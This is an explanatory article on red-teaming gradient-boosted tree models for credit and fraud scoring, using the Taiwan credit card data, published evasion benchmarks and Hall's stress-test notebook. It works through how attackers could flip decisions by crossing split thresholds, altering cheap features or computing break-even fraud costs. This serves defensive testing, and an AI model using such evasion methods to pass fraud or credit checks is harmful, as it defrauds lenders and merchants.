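# Red-teaming gradient-boosted tree models on tabular data

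## What a boosted tree model is and what it means to red-team one

A gradient-boosted tree model, or boosted tree model, predicts an outcome from a table of features by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The best-known libraries are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, all open source. Banks use these models to score loan applications and card transactions, insurers to score claims, and security firms to score software files. Red-teaming a boosted tree model means attacking it under agreed rules to find, before an adversary does, the inputs, data changes or queries that make it fail.

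Which attacks work depends on how the model computes its score. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and it is easier to follow with real columns.

### The Taiwan credit card data

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016) holds records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, with 23 inputs for each customer and one outcome, which is whether the customer defaulted. Five inputs describe the customer and the account (credit limit in New Taiwan dollars, sex, education, marital status, age). The other eighteen are monthly histories from April to September 2005, with six columns each for repayment status, bill amount and amount paid. No values are missing.

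The default rate in these records is 22.1%, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), which used them as one of 14 credit-default datasets. A rule that approved everybody would be correct for 77.9% of customers, which is one reason to distrust an accuracy figure reported alone for any model of these data.

The most important column for the examples is PAY_0, the repayment status in September 2005, the latest month on file. A value of −1 means the customer paid on time, 1 means one month late, 2 means two months late, and so on up to 9 for nine months or more. The published scale doesn't define 0, so a tester has to agree on its meaning with the data's owner before treating it as a legitimate input. Testers have already put a model of these customers through a published stress test, which provides an outside comparison.

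### From a tree to a decision

A decision tree sorts rows of data through a series of yes-or-no tests. The first might be whether a customer's PAY_0 is below 1.5, where 1.5 is called the split threshold. Customers below the threshold go left and the rest go right. Each branch applies further tests until the customer reaches a leaf, where the tests end. By default, XGBoost allows up to six tests in a row, so a tree has at most 64 leaves.

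Each leaf holds a number. In a boosted tree model that number is neither a class nor a probability, only an amount to add to a running total. With K trees the total for a customer x is

F(x) = F₀ + f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

where F₀ is a starting score common to everybody and each f is the leaf value that one tree assigns. The total F is the margin. To turn it into a probability of default the model applies the logistic function:

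p = 1 / (1 + e^(−F))

A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 2 gives 88%, and a margin of −1.26 gives 22.1%, the Taiwan default rate.

Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn a probability into a decision. Suppose a lender refuses credit to anyone whose predicted probability is above 30%, which is a margin of −0.85. To be approved, an applicant needs the starting score and the leaf values to add up to less than −0.85. Most attacks on decisions are ways of moving that sum to the side of the cut-off the attacker wants.

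### How training fills the leaves

Training adds the trees one at a time. Before each new tree, the algorithm computes two numbers for every training row from the loss, the function that measures how wrong the current prediction is. The first, g, is the slope of the loss with respect to the margin. The second, h, is its curvature. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* carries out the derivation for any smooth loss. For the logistic loss, the usual choice with yes-or-no outcomes, differentiating gives

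g = p − y  and  h = p(1 − p)

where y is 1 for a customer who defaulted and 0 for one who did not. So g is just the current error, negative where the model has underrated the risk, and h is a measure of how undecided the current prediction is. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as p nears 0 or 1.

Write G for the sum of g over all the rows in a leaf and H for the sum of h. Up to a constant, giving the leaf the value w changes the training objective by approximately Gw + ½(H + λ)w². That is a parabola in w, and its lowest point is

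w = −G / (H + λ)

Here λ (lambda) is a penalty on large leaf values, 1 by default. Training then multiplies w by the learning rate, 0.3 by default, so each tree makes only part of the correction and later trees can make the rest. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the library, presents this shrinkage as a way to prevent overfitting.

In an invented example, 100 customers start with a score that corresponds to a 22.1% probability of default. The first tree splits them at PAY_0 = 1.5. Twenty are two or more months late, and 14 of those defaulted. Each of the 14 has g = 0.221 − 1 = −0.779, and each of the 6 who repaid has g = 0.221, so G = 14 × (−0.779) + 6 × 0.221 = −9.58. Each of the 20 has h = 0.221 × 0.779 = 0.172, so H = 20 × 0.172 = 3.44. The leaf value is −G / (H + 1) = 9.58 / 4.44 = 2.16, which becomes 0.65 after multiplying by the learning rate of 0.3. This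 raises the margin for these customers from −1.26 to −0.61, which corresponds to a probability of 35.1%.

The other 80 customers include 8 who defaulted. Their leaf has G = 9.68 and H = 13.77, which gives w = −0.66, or −0.20 after applying the learning rate, and lowers their predicted default probability to 18.9%. Neither leaf's prediction is near the observed rates of 70% and 10% yet, and the second tree is fitted to the remaining errors.

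The position of the split comes from the same two sums. For every candidate threshold, training computes

gain = ½ [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)²/(H_L + H_R + λ) ] − γ

with L and R for the left and right sides and γ (gamma) for a fixed charge per extra leaf, zero by default. The split at 1.5 scores 13.5. Training keeps whichever candidate scores highest.

The parameter min_child_weight, 1 by default, limits how few customers can form a leaf by setting the smallest H a leaf may have, though it is easily mistaken for a minimum number of rows. In the first tree of the example, each row adds 0.172 to H, so six customers are enough. Once the model predicts a 2% chance of default for a group, each row adds only 0.0196, and a leaf needs 52. This matters for tampered data because changing one label from default to repaid raises G by 1, which lowers the leaf value by 1/(H + λ).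 Before the learning rate is applied, that drop is 0.23 in the leaf of twenty late payers and would be 0.49 in a leaf of six.

### Why small changes can have large effects

Every input that reaches a given leaf of a tree receives the same number. Chen and Guestrin write this as f(x) = w_q(x), where q(x) is the index of the leaf that x reaches. Most of the characteristic failures of boosted tree models follow from this property.

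Each tree's output is constant over boxes, so the sum of the trees is constant over smaller boxes. Suppose a model's trees split the September bill at 20,000 and 21,500 dollars, with no threshold in between. Bills of 20,100 and 21,400 then produce identical scores, all else equal. But if a bill rises from 19,999 to 20,001, every tree whose path for this customer includes a split at 20,000 may return a different leaf value, and the margin jumps by the sum of those differences. The size of that jump has no fixed relation to the size of the change in the bill, whereas a logistic regression would multiply the two-dollar change by a coefficient.

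The one-tree example already has this defect, and it would matter to a borrower. At a 30% cut-off, a customer with PAY_0 = 1 is approved at 18.9% and one with PAY_0 = 2 is refused at 35.1%, with no value in between. In this case the predicted risk at least rises with the delay, as it should. With hundreds of trees, a further month's delay can easily lower the predicted risk for some combination of the other columns, unless the developer has imposed a monotonic constraint, a training rule that lets the prediction move in only one direction as a feature rises.

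Someone with the model file can also list the places where the jumps happen. XGBoost's default training method sorts the values of each numeric feature into at most 256 bins and places thresholds only at the bin edges. A search that tries one value in each interval between thresholds finds every output the model can produce when only that feature changes. Combinations of features are harder to search because each added feature multiplies the number of boxes.

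The score stops changing outside the range of the training data. Every threshold comes from values that occurred in training, so once a bill exceeds the highest threshold on that column, increasing it further has no effect. Bills of ten million and ten billion dollars get the same score, all else equal. This prevents an absurd input from producing an absurdly large output, as it might in a linear model. But the score also doesn't indicate that the input is abnormal. If a data-entry error adds three zeros to a bill, the model treats it like the largest bills on file, with the same apparent confidence.

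The gradient in gradient boosting is the slope of the loss with respect to the *prediction*. Many attacks on neural networks use a different slope, that of the output with respect to the *inputs*, which shows which direction to nudge each feature. For a boosted tree model, that slope is zero inside every box and undefined at the edges, so an attack that depends on it gets no information. An attacker can still find the jumps at the edges by search, so it is a mistake to treat the lack of a useful slope as robustness.

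In XGBoost, each split has a default direction for rows in which the feature is missing. Chen and Guestrin describe how training chooses it: the algorithm scores each candidate threshold with the missing rows sent left and then with them sent right, and keeps the better option. This is a reasonable way to use whatever missing values reveal about the people in the training data, but the model keeps the same direction even if values later go missing for a different reason. For example, if income was missing mainly for long-standing customers whom the branch had never asked, a blank income leads towards a low-risk leaf, and a new applicant who leaves the field blank next year will follow the same path.

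The Taiwan data have no missing values, so sending missing values left or right at a split gives exactly the same gain. The software breaks this tie by convention when it sets the default direction at every split. A model trained on these records will still return a score for a customer whose PAY_0 fails to arrive from the billing system, but nothing in the training data shows how a missing PAY_0 should affect that score.

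### Where boosted trees stand in 2026

Chen and Guestrin reported that XGBoost was used in 17 of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle described on its blog during 2015. The problems included predicting advertising clicks and classifying malware. Boosted trees remained the leading method for tabular data for most of the following decade.

That is no longer true in general. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 datasets, already found neural networks matching or beating boosted trees. The larger change came from tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables, mostly synthetic. They take the labelled rows of a new dataset as context and predict the remaining rows without retraining. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets in its BeyondArena benchmark. It found the pretrained models competitive or better up to about 100,000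 training rows, while tuned trees and conventional neural networks stayed ahead on larger tables and on grouped data, where the test rows come from customers, hospitals or countries absent from training. Several of the paper's authors work for Prior Labs, which develops pretrained tabular models, so the finding that such models lose on large and grouped data is easier to believe because it runs against their employer's interest.

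The field moves quickly, so the latest leaderboard is a better guide than any single paper. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which presents its own pretrained model, reproduces BeyondArena's standings as of October 2026. The ratings use Elo, the chess rating system, with XGBoost at its default settings fixed at 1,000. On the 98 classification datasets, the leader is a pretrained model named Kumo-Tabular, rated 1,405. CatBoost, tuned and averaged over several versions, is rated 1,169, and XGBoost with the same treatment is rated 1,109. On the usual Elo scale, the gap between Kumo-Tabular and CatBoost means that Kumo-Tabular would do better on roughly four datasets in five.

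An Elo rating reflects how often a model wins but reveals little about the margin, and in credit scoring the margins are thin. Baesens and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter receives a higher score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Averaged over their 14 datasets, the pretrained TabPFN-3 reached 0.764, CatBoost 0.750 and XGBoost 0.725. With samples capped at 30,000 rows, the size of the Taiwan data, TabPFN-3 led CatBoost by 0.763 to 0.754 on the nine datasets large enough to include. They still describe boosting as the standard solution for a highly accurate scorecard. They also list the drawbacks of a pretrained model for a lender, including possible licence fees, heavier computation at prediction time and dependence on an outside supplier. A bank might well decide that a gain of about 0.01 in AUC does not justify these drawbacks.

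So there are many boosted tree models to test, and there probably will be for years. But none of these comparisons measures what happens when someone chooses the inputs to get a particular answer.

### What red-teaming adds to validation

The term "red team" comes from war games. In American exercises during the Cold War, the red team played the Soviet side and tried to beat the blue team's plan by any means a real opponent might use. People in computer security adopted the term for teams that break into an organisation's own systems with its permission. Red-teaming a model is a planned attempt, under agreed rules, to make it fail in ways that an adversary or bad luck could cause.

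Unlike red-teaming, ordinary validation measures average performance. A developer holds back some rows, scores them and reports an average, such as the AUC. This average is reliable only to the extent that the held-back rows resemble future rows, and they can differ even without an attacker. *Beyond IID* illustrates this with two people working on the same fraud data. One wants to flag past transactions for investigation, and can test on a random sample of them. The other wants to block new transactions as they happen, so she should test on rows that come strictly later than the training data. A random sample would suit her purpose only if the future looked like a shuffled past, and it would make some models look better than they are.

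An attacker deliberately chooses inputs that don't resemble the test set. In the earlier example, the model's output jumps when the bill crosses 20,000 dollars. If no customer in the test set is close to that threshold, the jump doesn't affect the average over the test set, however large it is. If three out of six thousand are, it has almost no effect. But an applicant who knows about the threshold can place himself next to it every time. A model can therefore have a good test score and still be easy to exploit. A larger test set won't settle whether it is, because the rows are still drawn by chance rather than chosen by an attacker.

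Some failures cannot be found with a test set. *Security for Machine Learning*, a chapter of the O'Reilly book *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* by Hall, Curtis and Pandey (2023), lists four main threats: insiders who alter the training data or software, outsiders who manipulate the system's decisions, outsiders who steal its logic or training data, and malicious code hidden in third-party components. According to the chapter, textbook assessment will not detect them. Stolen training data is the clearest example, since a model can reveal who was in its training set even if all its predictions are correct.

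Many readers will know red-teaming from chatbots, but the habits do not transfer well. A chatbot accepts almost any text, so testers can always try a new phrasing, and someone must then judge whether the reply was harmful. A credit model accepts 23 numbers and returns one, and a program can check thousands of times a minute whether that number crossed the cut-off and flipped the decision. The harder part is finding a realistic input. Anyone can type a sentence that defeats a chatbot, but a row that defeats a credit model may describe a customer who could not exist, such as one whose August bill contradicts the September one, or may require someone to alter the repayment history inside the bank. An exercise that counts such rows as successes will report an alarming number of them without finding anything an applicant could do.

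The same book comes closest to a worked example of the whole exercise. In *Red-Teaming XGBoost*, Hall, Curtis and Pandey train two XGBoost classifiers on structured data, one in the standard way and one with constraints and strong L2 regularisation (a large λ in the leaf formula). They then attack both, partly to explain the attacks and partly to test whether transparency and a large λ are adequate countermeasures. The leaf of twenty late payers shows why a large λ might help. Raising λ from 1 to 10 cuts the leaf's value from 2.16 to 0.71 and the effect of one changed label from 0.23 to 0.07. This protection may not last, because later trees train on the error left by the smaller leaf value and can rebuild the same jump in smaller steps.

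Hall, Curtis and Pandey divide their attacks by who could carry them out. They assign model extraction (rebuilding a model from its answers) and adversarial examples (inputs altered to get a chosen decision) to outsiders, because both require only access to the scoring service. They assign data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and backdoors (planted patterns that make the model give a chosen output) to insiders, because these require changes to the modelling pipeline. Membership inference (working out whether a given person's record was in the training data) belongs with extraction, since it also lets an outsider obtain something the owner meant to keep private. The division is a sensible starting point, though a bank also has brokers, data suppliers and contractors who don't fit neatly into either group.

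## Who might attack, what they can change and what it costs them

A red team starts by writing a threat model, which states who attacks, what they want, what they know, what they can change and what it costs them. Splitting attackers only into insiders and outsiders is too coarse for planning an exercise. An applicant who wants one loan and a gang that wants two thousand are both outsiders, but a limit of three applications per person stops only the applicant.

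### Goals, knowledge and queries

For a lender, an insurer or a security firm, the candidates usually include these:

| Attacker | Goal | Access | Gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | One approval | Application form, reasons for past refusals | One loan | Few attempts, under a real name |
| Fraud ring | Many payments or loans accepted | Stolen cards and identities, yes-or-no answers | Everything that gets through | Price of cards, accounts and devices |
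| Hostile competitor | Harm to a rival, such as getting its software flagged as malicious | Files or complaints it can submit about the rival | The rival's lost customers | Needs to affect somebody else's row |
| Copier | A working copy of the model | Scoring service, through an ordinary account | Saved development cost | Query limits, contracts |
| Employee or contractor | A bribe, or a friend's loan | Training data, code or model file | Varies | Logs, reviews, dismissal |
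| Honest applicant | Better terms | Advice from brokers and forums | The same loan, cheaper | Unwillingness to lie |

Honest applicants belong in the table because they also change their scores. Paying down a card two days before applying is legitimate, and a borrower who calls a holiday loan "home improvement" because a broker suggested it may think that is legitimate too. Computer scientists call the study of this behaviour strategic classification. A tester can search for honest and fraudulent changes with the same program but should count them separately, because a lender can prosecute someone for forgery but not for following good advice.

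*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) classifies attackers by their knowledge of the model, the training data and the domain, meaning the rules that relate one feature to another. In the first of its five cases, the attacker has the model file and all the training data. In the second, the attacker has the data but can only query the model. In the other three, the attacker cannot reach the model and instead attacks a surrogate, an imitation trained on the full training set, part of it or similar data from elsewhere. Each case comes with or without domain knowledge, which makes ten in total. The scheme is a good checklist for knowledge, but it leaves out money and insiders who can write to the training data.

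The threat model should state the query budget as a separate number. One attack in that paper, a genetic search, makes 100 calls to the model in each of 100 generations, or 10,000 queries for a single row. That is easy to run on a test copy but unrealistic for someone filling in loan applications. A card thief can get closer to that number, because every attempted purchase returns an answer. The threat model should also state what the model returns for each query. An attacker who sees a probability can tell whether the last change helped, while one who sees only a refusal gets almost no guidance.

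### Sorting the features

Next, the tester goes through the columns and asks who could alter each value, and how. Four groups cover most of a credit model:

| Group | Examples | Ways to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Age, date the account opened | None, short of a false identity |
| Verified by a third party | Credit bureau score, salary confirmed by an employer | A real change, a forged document, an accomplice at the source |
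| Self-reported | Education, marital status, purpose of the loan | Typing something else |
| Computed internally | Repayment status, share of the credit limit in use | Indirectly through the raw inputs, or directly by an employee |

How easily a feature can be changed depends on the attacker, so any grouping of features by that measure has to specify who the attacker is. In the Taiwan data, PAY_0, the September repayment status, comes from the bank's own records. A customer can improve it only by paying on time, which takes money and at least a month, while a clerk with access to the billing system could change it in a minute. The September bill is harder to classify, because the bank computes it but a customer can lower it by moving the debt to another lender.

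Researchers disagree about how many features to treat as fixed. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) presents TabularBench, a benchmark that includes loans from the American lender Lending Club, and does not let attackers change the 19 loan features that the lender controls. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) lets the attacker change 28 of 33 features in a set of home-loan applications, including family status and whether the applicant has children. It assigns those changes a high cost instead of forbidding them. Assigning a high cost is safer, because the search for attacks skips any feature marked as fixed.

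### What makes a change feasible

A feasible change is one that could occur in the real world and would pass the system's checks. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* sorts the conditions into four types:

- **Mutability:** which features the attacker can alter at all.
- **Boundaries:** the lowest and highest value of each feature.
- **Type:** whether a feature is continuous, a whole number or a category.
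- **Relations:** rules that connect two or more features.

Categorical features often need another constraint. Many developers use one-hot encoding, which replaces a column such as marital status with one yes-or-no column for each status. Exactly one of those columns must contain a 1 in each row, but a search that treats them as separate features can produce a customer who is both married and single.

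Arithmetic relations between features are harder to handle. Suppose a model uses the bill, the credit limit and the ratio of the two. If an attacker lowers the bill from 40,000 to 20,000 dollars on a limit of 50,000, the ratio has to fall from 0.8 to 0.4. The lender's software would never produce a row that still has 0.8, so the search must recompute derived features after every change.

Simonetto and colleagues turn each relation into a penalty that is zero when a row satisfies the relation. For a rule a ≤ b the penalty is max(0, a − b), and for a = b it is |a − b|. In their credit example, open accounts cannot exceed total accounts, so an applicant with seven open accounts and five in total gets a penalty of 2. When a row must satisfy both of two rules, the penalties add up, and when either rule is enough, the smaller penalty counts. A search can reduce the total penalty, and a checker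 then accepts only rows whose total is zero.

Lists of constraints contain mistakes. An easy way to find them is to run the list over the real data first, since genuine rows satisfy every true constraint by definition. For example, a plausible rule is that a customer three months late in September was at least two months late in August. If hundreds of the 30,000 Taiwan customers break that rule, either the rule or the tester's reading of the codes is wrong.

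TabularBench enforces constraints strictly in credit scoring, phishing, malware, botnet traffic and intensive-care survival. It attacks only correctly classified rows from the class that matters, such as loan requests the model should refuse. If an attack returns a row that breaks a constraint, the benchmark restores the original row and counts the attack as a failure. This corresponds to a lender whose system quarantines and rejects inconsistent applications.

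The benchmark tests neural networks, not boosted trees, but its lesson about measurement should carry over. Among networks with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore the constraints and robustness to attacks that obey them. An attack that ignores the constraints produces rows the benchmark will reject, which makes a model look safer than it is. If the tester never checks the rows, the model looks less safe than it is, because impossible rows such as the married-and-single customer count as successes. Attacks that obey the constraints can still sharply reduce accuracy. On the loan data, they cut the accuracy of one network, TabTransformer, from 69.5% to 7.9%, while another, STG, fell only from 66.4% to 53.6%.

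### Measuring the size of a change

Most research on evasion also limits how large a change may be, using a distance. If dᵢ is the change in feature i, the usual distances are:

- L0 = the number of features that changed
- L1 = |d₁| + |d₂| + … + |dₙ|
- L2 = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)
- L∞ (L-infinity) = the largest |dᵢ|

Suppose a Taiwan customer's September bill falls from 21,000 to 19,000 dollars and their PAY_0 falls from 2 to 1. L0 is 2, L1 is 2,001, and L2 and L∞ are both 2,000 after rounding. The one-month change in payment delay has almost no effect on L1, L2 or L∞, although it is much harder to make than the change in the bill. If the tester instead rescales both columns to run from 0 to 1, using a range of 1,000,000 dollars for the bill and ten steps for PAY_0, the changes become 0.002 and 0.1, and the bill has little effect on those three norms. The formulas don't specify a scaling,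 so the tester has to choose one.

These limits on distance became standard in image research, where all the numbers in an input measure the same kind of thing, the colour of a pixel. If each number changes only slightly, a person sees the same picture, so the correct label hasn't changed and a new answer from the classifier must be an error.

Tabular data has no equivalent of two images looking the same. Kireev and colleagues ask whether anyone would perceive a change in a transaction from $200 to $201, or a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone. The question has no sensible answer, and a thief has no reason to care about it. If only software reads the row, a change from $200 to $2,000 may go unnoticed too. TabularBench still uses an L2 limit, on the ground that nobody has compared the proposed alternatives with one another or with human judgement.

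Without the distance limit, a change to the input can also change the correct answer. A refused customer who clears her debts has moved far from her original record, and the model is right to approve her. Kireev and colleagues don't require the true class to stay the same. They argue that any feasible change within the attacker's budget is a threat if it achieves the attacker's goal. That is convincing for fraud, since a stolen card is still stolen whatever phone the thief uses. In credit it would count genuine improvement as an attack, so the tester also needs to require that the change leave the real risk of default the same. This would still count moving a debt to another lender as an attack, but not paying it off.

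### Cost and utility

Kireev and colleagues measure a change by its price. They write c(x, x′) for what an attacker pays to turn the row x into x′, with a cost of zero only if nothing changes. The price can cover categories as well as numbers, and raising a value can cost more than lowering it. In their experiments the total is the sum over features:

c(x, x′) = c₁(x₁, x₁′) + c₂(x₂, x₂′) + … + cₙ(xₙ, xₙ′)

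A cost-bounded attacker has a budget ε and looks for a feasible x′ that flips the decision with c(x, x′) ≤ ε. This attacker would spend as much to pass a $5 purchase as a $5,000 one, so the paper adds a second kind, who cares about profit. If g is the gain from a successful attack, its utility is

u = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

and the attacker proceeds only when u is at least τ, the smallest profit worth having. If the gain stays the same whatever the attacker changes, the condition becomes c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ, which gives every row a budget of its own. A thief who wants at least $10 of profit will spend up to $190 to pass a $200 purchase but only $5 to pass a $15 one. The gain can also absorb the risk of getting caught: a 5% chance of losing $1,000 takes $50 off it.

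The defender has to estimate these costs from outside, but a low estimate is safe because a model that withstands attackers with low costs will also withstand those with higher costs.

For the home loans, the assumed prices run from $0.10 for applying at a different hour to $10 for a new phone number, $100 for putting a car in someone else's name for a while and $1,000 for a fake diploma. The most interesting entry is the score from an outside credit agency. A person can raise it by "piggybacking", paying somebody with a good record to share their credit. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal moves the score halfway to the maximum of 1 and costs $10,000. With C for the price of one deal, the cost is

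c = C · log₂[(1 − x) / (1 − x′)]

so going from 0.9 to 0.95 costs as much as going from 0.5 to 0.75. Measured by L1, L2 or L∞, the first move would look five times smaller than the second.

The experiments covered three datasets and three models: logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network TabNet. The first dataset describes about 3,400 Twitter accounts, some of them bots, and the gain from disguising a bot is its number of followers. Averaged over the three models, 87% of attacks succeeded with no limit on spending, but only 22% did when the attack had to at least break even. Reporting only the 87% would therefore overstate the success rate of break-even attacks about fourfold.

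The defender did worse on the other datasets. On roughly 600,000 card transactions, where the gain was the purchase amount, the break-even condition lowered the attack success rate only from 68% to 56%, and a $10 budget was enough for 45%. The average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. On the 300,000 home-loan applications, the average was between $400,000 and $600,000. That figure counts the whole loan as profit, which is reasonable for a borrower who never meant to repay but greatly overstates the gain for one who did.

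Kireev and colleagues also trained models with every alterable feature blanked out, a simple comparison worth copying. Accuracy barely fell on the bot data, from 77.5% to 77.3%, but it fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on the card transactions and from 68.0% to 55.6% on the home loans, where guessing gets 50%. Most of the home-loan model's accuracy above chance therefore comes from features that, on these assumptions, an attacker can pay to change.

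The researchers assumed all the prices, taking some from darknet markets. They treat the features an attacker can change as independent, so their feasible set is looser than TabularBench's. A red team would benefit from combining these prices with TabularBench's constraints.

### An example with prices

For the card transactions, Kireev and colleagues price a change of device type at $0.10, a change of email domain at $0.20 and a different type of payment card at $20. Suppose the model flags a thief's $15 purchase, and the thief could get it through either by using a debit card instead of a credit card or by changing both the device type and the email domain. All three features are one-hot encoded, so changing a category switches one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1.

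| | Different card | New device and email |
|---|---|---|
| Features changed | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | 2 | 4 |
| L2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| L∞ | 1 | 1 |
| Cost | $20 | $0.30 |
| Utility | −$5 | $14.70 |

A test that allows L2 changes of up to 1.5 will report the card swap as an attack, although it loses the thief $5, but excludes the switch to a new device and email, which earns the thief $14.70 each time.

Adding up costs row by row also overstates the cost of the attack in this example, because the thief can reuse the debit card once he has bought it. Three purchases of $15 bring in $45 for one outlay of $20, which makes the attack profitable. The threat model for a fraud ring should therefore separate one-time costs from costs per attempt.

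### What people actually do

An experiment in Nairobi measured such costs directly. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a smartphone app that imitates digital credit, small loans for which lenders score people by how they use their phones. The earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports 1,557 participants and cites an estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding.

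In some weeks the app offered participants no incentive to change their behaviour. In others it offered a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text message sent after six in the evening, up to 1,000 shillings. The cost of changing a behaviour can be inferred from how much people respond. If a change of d units costs ½cd² and each unit earns β, a person does best by changing β/c units, so someone who hardly responds to a large reward must have a high c.

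Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, put c at 0.035 US cents for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.93 for a call with someone outside the phone's contact list. By the formula, twenty extra texts in a week cost a typical participant 7 cents of effort, twenty extra calls cost 96 cents, and twenty extra calls with non-contacts cost $3.86. A developer might well treat these columns as interchangeable despite the large differences in cost.

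The researchers also asked people hypothetical questions about these costs. The answers implied that a call was only 1.4 times as costly as a text, against nearly 14 times in the experiment. Respondents also thought that receiving more texts would be harder than making more calls, when it was about as cheap as sending texts. Red teams usually estimate costs by interviewing fraud staff, and these errors are a reason to be wary of such estimates. Rough estimates can still be better than none. According to the researchers' model, when everyone knows the prediction rule, using the survey costs would achieve about four-fifths of the improvement that the measured costs bring in predicting income, but none of the improvement in predicting intelligence.

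When participants saw the formula behind their reward, ordinary decision rules performed 23% worse, while rules trained to anticipate manipulation performed 9.3% worse. These rules were all linear, so each extra text earned participants a little more. A boosted tree model's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so the measured costs may carry over to it, but the pattern of responses probably won't. Participants also didn't have to repay a loan or risk a fraud charge.

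Detailed public accounts of attacks on deployed tabular models are scarce. Björkegren and colleagues cite press reports from 2015 and 2017 on digital lenders whose borrowers had learned which behaviours raise their credit limits. Piggybacking is common enough that the credit bureau Experian has published an explanation of it. In a 2019 demonstration, researchers at the firm Skylight Cyber got malicious files past Cylance's antivirus product, which relied on a machine-learned score, by appending text from a video game. O'Reilly's security chapter mentions a real-world case in which Islamic State operatives blurred their logos to get past social media filters, but that case concerns images. Lenders that lose money to such attacks have good reason to keep quiet, so the scarcity of accounts is poor evidence that the attacks are rare.

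### The rules of the exercise

Once the threat model exists, the team and the model's owner agree on rules in writing. The team needs someone who understands boosted trees, someone who knows how data reach the model, and someone from fraud or claims who has seen what people try. It should report to someone who isn't responsible for the model's success. The developers explain the system and correct misunderstandings, but they don't choose the rows or grade the results. Complete outsiders are more independent but slower, since they may need a week to learn what a PAY_0 of 0 means. A mixed team with an outside leader is a reasonable compromise.

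The team works on a test copy that makes no decisions about real customers. The copy should include the whole path from the application form to the decision: input checks, computed features, the model file, the cut-off and the query limits. If the team attacks only the model file, it will report rows that the form would have refused. The rules also specify who authorised the exercise, how the team will store customer records and when it will delete them.

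A team that stops at its first success can't tell how common successes are, and one that keeps going until it succeeds usually will. It is better to set the number of rows, the queries per row and the working days for each attacker before testing starts, and to finish the plan whatever the team finds. The exception is a flaw that someone could exploit today, which the team reports to the owner the same day.

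Success criteria come last and matter most, because once the results are in, the owner can always call the attacker's budget unrealistic, and the team can always enlarge it. For the Taiwan model, an agreed criterion might read as follows:

The attacker is a refused customer who acts alone, has no access to the model file and may apply three times. She may misstate her education and marital status and lower her September bill by moving debt to another lender, but she may not alter PAY_0. Her budget is $2,000. An attempt succeeds if the predicted probability of default falls from above 30% to 30% or less, the row meets every constraint and her total debt is unchanged. The model fails if attempts succeed for more than 2% of the sampled customers.

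The 2% figure is a business decision, and the sample has to be large enough to distinguish it from 4%. The team would write a separate criterion for the billing clerk that includes PAY_0 among the features he can change.

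## Stress tests with missing values, extreme inputs, weak segments and changed conditions

A stress test measures how a model's scores change when data is damaged or conditions shift without an attacker. The tester might simulate a stopped billing feed, a clerk typing three extra zeros, or a doubling of unemployment. These tests are worth running first because they take little effort and an adversary can often cause the same problems deliberately.

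The published stress test of the Taiwan customers is a notebook by Hall (2019), who later co-wrote the O'Reilly book. It shows the code next to the results, so readers can check whether the code does what the text describes. In several places it does not, and these discrepancies are as useful to a red team as the findings.

Hall split the 30,000 customers at random into 20,946 training rows and 9,054 test rows. He trained an XGBoost model with trees up to 15 splits deep, a learning rate of 0.08 and a monotonic constraint on each of the 23 features. Training stopped after 50 rounds without an improvement in test AUC. The best version had 101 trees and a test AUC of 0.781.

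The test rows were therefore used both to help choose the model and to evaluate it. The effect is slight here, because the test AUC stayed between 0.7810 and 0.7815 from the 59th tree to the 151st, while chance alone moves an AUC measured on 9,000 such rows by about 0.006. The tuning values could be a bigger problem, because Hall describes them as previously discovered but doesn't show which rows he used to discover them.

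The constraints are more suspect. Hall set the direction of each one from the sign of the feature's correlation with default. The direction is obvious for PAY_0, which has a correlation of 0.32, but the April bill's correlation is −0.005, less than one standard error from zero, so its sign could easily be due to chance. All six bills have slightly negative correlations, probably because customers with high credit limits run up large bills and seldom default. The constraints therefore prevent a larger bill from ever raising the predicted risk. If a refused customer lowered her September bill by moving debt elsewhere, her predicted risk would stay the same or rise.

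### Varying one feature at a time

Partial dependence is the average prediction when every row has the same value in one column. The tester picks a value v, writes it into the column for all n test rows, scores the altered rows and takes the mean:

PD(v) = (1/n) × [p(x₁ with v) + p(x₂ with v) + … + p(xₙ with v)]

Repeating this over a range of values gives a curve. Hall did it for PAY_0 and also recorded the log loss, which is −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

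| PAY_0 set to | Average predicted default | Loss for customers who repaid | Loss for customers who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 16.5% | 0.160 | 1.582 |
| −2 | 16.5% | 0.160 | 1.582 |
| −1 | 17.5% | 0.172 | 1.523 |
| 0 | 17.6% | 0.173 | 1.520 |
| 1 | 26.1% | 0.280 | 1.136 |
| 2 | 55.7% | 0.809 | 0.484 |
| 3 | 55.7% | 0.809 | 0.484 |
| 10 | 55.7% | 0.809 | 0.484 |

Nearly all the change in the prediction comes between 0 and 2. Going from one month late to two adds 29.5 percentage points, and the next eight months add almost nothing. Few customers in the data are more than two months late, so the trees have little data to learn from in that range, and the constraint holds the prediction near its level at 2. Hall finds this reasonable but suggests passing such customers to human case workers, which seems right.

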